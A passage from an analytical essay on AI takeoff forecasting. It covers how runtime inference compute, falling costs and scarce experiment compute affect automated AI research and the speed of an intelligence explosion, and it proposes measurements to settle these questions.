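The lower thresholds in the table above, 34% and 51%, assume that a company gets both better researchers and more of them from the same progress, which isn't always possible. Suppose a new training method lets the company build a much better model that costs as much to run as the old one, or a smaller model that matches the old one and costs a fifth as much to run. A survey of prices at fixed capability would record a fivefold gain in runtime efficiency. But if the company has chips for 1,000 copies of the old model, it can run either 1,000 copies of the better model or 5,000 copies of the small one, not 5,000 copies of the better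 one.

In the formula *B* × *K* × *C*^γ, *B* should measure how much cheaper the newest model itself has become to run. A forecaster who uses the falling price of last year's capability for *B* and also credits the company with this year's capability counts the training method twice. Some techniques improve both efficiencies at once, but the forecaster should count both gains only if the data show that the company gets them together.

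Falling prices are also a poor measure because they combine several effects. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. These declines reflect better hardware, changes in pricing, and savings from distillation and from training small models for longer. A company with fixed compute would have to take the extra training compute for distillation and longer training from other uses.

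Capability scores cause a similar problem, because every score is measured with some runtime budget. Suppose a new model scores five index points higher than the old one, but two of those points come from thinking ten times as long. With γ = 0.3, five points make each researcher worth about 4.5 old ones. But the same chips can run only a tenth as many researchers at that budget, so the workforce is worth 0.45 times the old one. With the old thinking budget, the model gains three points and the workforce is worth about 2.5 times the old one. Combining the five-point gain with the old number of copies gives 4.5 times, which the company can't achieve with the same chips.

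Tadepalli's estimate of capability may contain some of this error, because it divides the growth in METR's time horizons between software and training compute, with no separate share for higher runtime spending. At the central estimates, only a large error would matter, since the return for capability would stay above 1 even if 70% of it came from larger runtime budgets.

TasteVal's trend also includes the effect of thinking time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly all the reasoning models at their highest setting and found that the best models' efficiency with experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put this trend into the AI Futures Model as a simple extrapolation, the chance that improving taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. A forecaster who added a gain for longer thinking would count part of the trend twice.

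*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* risks counting the same inference compute twice when it suggests that techniques applied after training could raise its estimate of growth from 25-fold to 75-fold a year. Some of those techniques make a model think longer, which uses more inference compute, but the estimate already assumes that growth in inference compute goes into running more instances.

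### What researchers would have to measure

Most of the quantities these models depend on have weak estimates or none.

| Quantity | What it determines | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of research at different thinking budgets | Whether longer thinking strengthens the feedback | TasteVal, with wide intervals |
| Progress with different numbers of agents | The parallelisation exponent and any ceiling on it | Mostly estimates for human researchers |
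| Time spent thinking and time spent waiting for experiments | The cost of serial thinking | No general estimate |
| Running cost of the newest model, and of a fixed capability | Runtime efficiency without double counting | Four estimates that vary more than tenfold |
| Exchange rate on AI research tasks | γ | Older studies of other tasks |
| Inference share of research spending | The weight of AI labour in Cunningham and colleagues' condition | None |
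| Runtime budget behind each capability score | How much of a gain comes from the model itself | Some benchmarks report effort or cost |

Companies could supply the spending figures from their own accounts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that governments consider requiring standard reports on AI research. It says that estimating the returns to research requires knowing how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI systems. OpenAI's figure for the median researcher's daily inference doesn't provide this breakdown, because it covers neither the company's total inference nor its other research costs.

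The rest would have to come from experiments. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time.

Varying how long each agent thinks in the same experiment would test the link directly. Researchers could divide 100 million tokens among 100 agents, 10 agents or one, then repeat the comparison with a billion tokens. If the best budget per agent stayed the same, extra runtime compute would be best used to run more researchers, as in the logarithmic example. If the best budget per agent grew with the total, cheaper inference would improve the researchers themselves, and a takeoff model would need a stronger feedback term.

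## Does buying quality with inference make takeoff faster or slower?

Whether a stronger feedback term makes takeoff faster depends on what "faster" means. It can mean that automated researchers of a given quality arrive sooner, that the change is more abrupt once they arrive, or that the acceleration sustains itself afterwards. In older debates, "slow takeoff" usually meant a gradual one, which could begin earlier than a "fast" one. Runtime compute may well make automated researchers arrive sooner and also make the change less abrupt.

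### Fewer copies on the first day

The best-known argument for a slower takeoff is that relying on inference would make it less abrupt. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the company can then use to run the model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. Ord points out that if a model gets its ability from 100 times more runtime compute instead of more training, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

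If developers reach human-level quality by spending more on inference, the first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Companies could deploy cheap systems at a profit immediately and spend the profit on chips for more copies. With expensive systems, that loop would start slowly, and safety researchers and governments could examine the systems before they had much effect.

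Even 1% as many agents could be a large number. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. If each agent needed 100 times as much compute, roughly 330,000 to 1.7 million could run, shared among everyone who owns the chips.

Research would also slow down less than the 1% figure suggests. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 for extra copies, a hundredfold cut in copies reduces the pace of progress to about 25% of its original level.

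Ord adds that the extra compute might make each system slower instead of reducing the number of copies. Amodei puts current AI systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them no faster than people and possibly ten times slower. Comparing tokens per day gives a higher estimate of 300 times human speed, because a large model writes about 100 tokens a second around the clock, while a person thinks at perhaps one token a second for eight hours a day. The table shows the remaining speed, as a multiple of human speed, if all the extra thinking happens in sequence.

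| Speed before extra thinking | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |

If the estimate of 300 is right, a model that needs 100 times as much thinking as usual still finishes before a person would. The estimate is very rough, because nobody knows how many tokens a human thought corresponds to. High speed shortens the wait for an answer, but the company still uses 100 times as much compute on each one, so it gets fewer answers from its chips.

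### Slower than what?

Ord describes a scenario in which trained models stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly, and most new ability comes from runtime compute. In this scenario, there would be fewer copies than if the same ability came from training, and takeoff would start more gradually. But if training also keeps improving, longer thinking is an extra option that a company can ignore whenever it isn't worth the money. It therefore can't delay the arrival of automated researchers, and it may make them arrive sooner.

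For example, suppose a company can afford to run 10,000 copies of its current model at ordinary effort, but the model matches a top researcher only at 1,000 times that effort. The company can run the equivalent of ten top researchers today. Suppose also that in two years a better-trained model will do equally good work at ordinary effort and cost the same to run. If the company waits for that model, it will go from no such researchers to 10,000 in one step.

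If it uses longer thinking in the meantime, any saving in runtime lets it run more top researchers. With costs falling fivefold a year, it has 50 after one year and 250 just before the new model arrives. Under Davidson and Houlden's exponent, going from 250 to 10,000 then makes progress about three times as fast. Longer thinking therefore brings top researchers two years earlier and makes the later jump smaller than it would otherwise have been. The new model may also arrive sooner, because the early researchers help to build it.

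How a forecaster defines an automated researcher determines whether the arrival date moves at all. In the AI Futures Model, an AI system has to be reasonably efficient to count as an automated coder, so an extremely expensive one wouldn't. By that definition, the company's first ten researchers might not count as an arrival, even if they were already speeding up its most important project.

### Previewing the next model

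Longer thinking might also make takeoff smoother by warning developers of what's coming. Suppose the next model will have 100 times the training compute of the current one, and that giving the current one 100 times the runtime compute makes up for the difference. The developer can then learn roughly what the next model will be able to do by running the current one with that much compute on a few important problems.

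This could make safety testing easier. At present, a developer may discover several dangerous abilities at once when it first tests a new model, before any safety training. With previews, it could check whether a model it already understands can design a dangerous weapon when given far more time than usual. New abilities would first appear one at a time and at high cost, in a model that had already been through safety testing.

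Running the current model with 100 times its usual runtime compute is probably not enough for a full preview, since at Ord's exchange rate it would need about 1,000 times.

A more basic objection is that a less capable thinker may never solve some problems, however long it works. If an expert solves a problem in a month, someone who has failed at it for 20 years probably won't solve it in 40. But going from 20 years to 40 only doubles the effort, while performance tends to improve steadily with each tenfold increase in runtime compute. A fairer comparison would be someone who fails after 100 months and then gets 10,000 months, which is more than 800 years and so too long to test on a human.

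Results from AI models support the objection when the gap between models is large. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take a person roughly ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 went beyond two hours. GPT-4o therefore could not have previewed GPT-5's performance on two-hour tasks. But GPT-4o had no special training in long reasoning, so previews may work better between one reasoning model and the next.

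A preview is therefore more informative when the older model succeeds. If it can do something dangerous with a huge inference budget, the next model can probably do it with a smaller one. If it fails, the next model may still succeed. A developer that wants to show its next model is safe has to rely on these failures, so previews are more useful for identifying dangers than for ruling them out.

### How long the price stays high

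The smoothing lasts only while good automated researchers remain expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that the cost of longer thinking is harder to avoid than that of training, because the company pays it on every use. The reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models added about 1% to their training cost, but most of their headline results needed 30 times as much inference. In the abstract of a preprint based on the essay, Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

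Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's data on performance at different levels of spending to estimate the hourly cost of agents, which is the cost of a task divided by the time a person would need for it. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour on the tasks where it gives the best value and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour on the longest tasks it can manage, and it fails at half of those.

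In this small set of models, the ones that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He suspects that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. If METR's price for o3 were three times too high, o3 would cost about the same as a person.

Epoch AI replies that these were all leading models when they came out, so the comparison can't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the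 cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year.

These findings are compatible, since the best available agent can get more expensive while last year's best gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in a large collection of benchmark prices. Much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, but the price of any given level of performance fell rapidly.

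The next table uses Epoch AI's range to show how long an automated researcher would take to become as cheap as the person it replaces.

| Initial cost relative to a person | If costs fall fivefold a year | If costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3 years |

Taken at face value, o3's $350 puts it in the first row. A price that high would delay widespread use by only a few months. Ord's argument matters much more if the first automated researchers cost hundreds of times as much as people.

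Costs might also fall more slowly than in the table. Epoch AI notes that very small models may be unable to work well as agents, and that models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in general use. The trend also includes better chips, which wouldn't help a company with fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that agents' demand for compute could soon exceed supply and raise the price of the most capable models, although smaller models would quickly catch up with today's best.

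A takeoff also depends on a series of increasingly capable researchers, so the high cost of running them can return at each new level. Suppose each new level of ability, when it first appears, needs ten times as much runtime compute as the previous level needs by then, and a company reaches two new levels a year. If costs at a fixed level fall tenfold a year, the number of copies the company can run of its newest researcher still falls tenfold a year. Ord would then be right that high costs persist at the frontier, even though the high cost of each level is temporary, as Epoch AI argues.

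Even then, a company might be willing to pay. A commenter in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* interprets an OpenAI post as arguing that the value of better AI is rising exponentially along with its cost. An automated researcher that costs ten times as much as a person could still be worth the money if its decisions determine how the company uses thousands of chips.

### How a gradual start could turn abrupt

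An AI system that uses a lot of compute could discover a way to do the same work with much less. If a company can run only 100 automated researchers because each thinks at great length, and they find a method that needs a hundredth of the compute, the company can run 10,000 on the same chips as soon as it adopts the method. High initial compute requirements would then delay the jump in the number of researchers but not prevent it. The jump could even be larger than usual, because the company may have bought many chips while each researcher needed so much compute.

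How likely this is depends on whether such large savings exist. Most of the gains described so far came from many improvements over months or years, and savings that arrive in small steps would add researchers gradually. A new kind of model might bring a larger saving at once, but the company would probably have to train it first, which takes time and compute.

The change could also look abrupt to outsiders if companies use most of their extra inference to train better models, for instance through repeated amplification and distillation. Ord warns, in work published by Forethought, that this could bring powerful AI sooner and leave outsiders less aware of it. Ord reads European Union law as requiring oversight of a powerful model only when a company deploys it. The deployed model would shock governments and the public more because they would have seen none of the intermediate ones.

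In that case, the final model might also be cheap to run. The company would have paid for the long thinking during training, so it could run many copies on the first day, and Ord's argument about fewer copies would no longer apply.

### Does scarce experiment compute stop the acceleration?

Progress may not keep accelerating even if automated research arrives early or starts abruptly. With a fixed number of chips, software improvements can supply more and better automated researchers, but those researchers may run short of compute for experiments. How much this shortage slows progress depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute.

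Whitfill and Wu estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using an *elasticity of substitution*. This elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The next table gives the condition for accelerating progress at each elasticity, where λ is the parallelisation exponent and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

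| Elasticity | Effect of fixed experiment compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Enough extra labour can make up for it | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | It reduces the value of extra labour | λ times labour's weight in research is greater than β |
| Below 1 | It puts a ceiling on research effort | β is negative, so improvements get easier to find |

With Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ is 0.6, β is 0.25 and labour's weight is 0.5. Progress accelerates easily in the first case, since 0.6 is well above 0.25. It accelerates only slightly in the second, since 0.3 is just above 0.25, and not at all in the third. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers alone cause an explosion.

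They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the baseline version, which measures experiment compute by the number of operations, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, so the two are good substitutes.

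But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. The other version therefore counts how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest models. Each of these became more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity can't be negative in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Data from the same companies can therefore support either answer, depending on what counts as an experiment.

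Neither estimate is very reliable. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. So in their data, the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run never changes. The second version controls for training compute, so its estimate reflects only how headcount moved with wages and prices, which is weak evidence about the value of experiments. The one-third figure also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, although the two may divide spending differently.

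The baseline result is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. However, 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to it to rule out either case.

### Why better researchers might help where more would not

In both versions, all labour has the same quality, so neither estimate directly tests what happens when a company uses inference to improve its researchers. But in the second version, researcher quality could change what Whitfill and Wu call *x*, which measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicts the result of a full-sized one, *x* is 1,000, and the compute for one full-sized run is enough for 1,000 useful experiments.

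Suppose a company has enough experiment compute for one full-sized training run, and its researchers can learn reliably from runs at a hundredth of that size. They can run 100 useful experiments. Hiring ten times as many equally good researchers leaves that number at 100, but making the researchers good enough to learn from runs at a thousandth of full size raises it to 1,000. When experiments are the only constraint, that improvement in quality makes ten times as much research possible with the same chips.

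Better researchers might also choose more informative experiments, stop hopeless ones sooner and avoid testing what past results already show. More researchers can help with some of this, for instance by checking a design for mistakes before it runs. But if none of them can predict the result of a large run from a small one, adding copies won't give them that ability.

Claude Opus 5's results on TasteVal tentatively suggest that longer thinking can provide some of this quality, but the model wasn't tested on predicting results at a larger scale. The company would also have to run the longer thinking without taking too many chips from experiments.

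Whitfill and Wu note that if *x* is fixed, it has no effect on whether an explosion occurs. A one-time improvement in extrapolation would speed up research, but the acceleration would sustain itself only if *x* kept rising as software improved. If experiments are the only constraint, Davidson and Houlden's values for λ and β imply that each doubling of software would have to increase the number of useful experiments by at least a third. Longer thinking alone probably couldn't sustain that increase, because its gains tend to level off for a given model. Some improvements also show their value only at large scale, so *x* may have a limit that even excellent researchers can't pass.

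### The call for experiments

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing data can't settle much more of this question. In one of their estimates, for example, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved about threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, these figures imply a return to research of just under 1. But if compute stops growing and only labour increases, the return falls by two-thirds, to about 0.3, and progress slows.

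That estimate leaves out research done elsewhere. OpenAI benefits from academic work, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the true return may be higher. The estimate also relies on an average rate of software progress that nobody has measured precisely.

Ho and Whitfill would rather randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much progress each group makes. If a group with a tenth of the compute makes almost as much progress, experiment compute is a weaker bottleneck than many people assume. They also propose testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is directly relevant to *x*.

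Neither experiment would show whether inference eases the bottleneck unless researchers also varied how long the AI agents think. They could run the same model at low and high effort on experiments of several sizes and ask it to predict which changes will still help in a run 100 times larger. If high effort lets the model predict equally well from smaller runs, inference compute is replacing experiment compute. Only a few companies could run this test near the frontier, because checking the predictions would require nearly full-size training runs.
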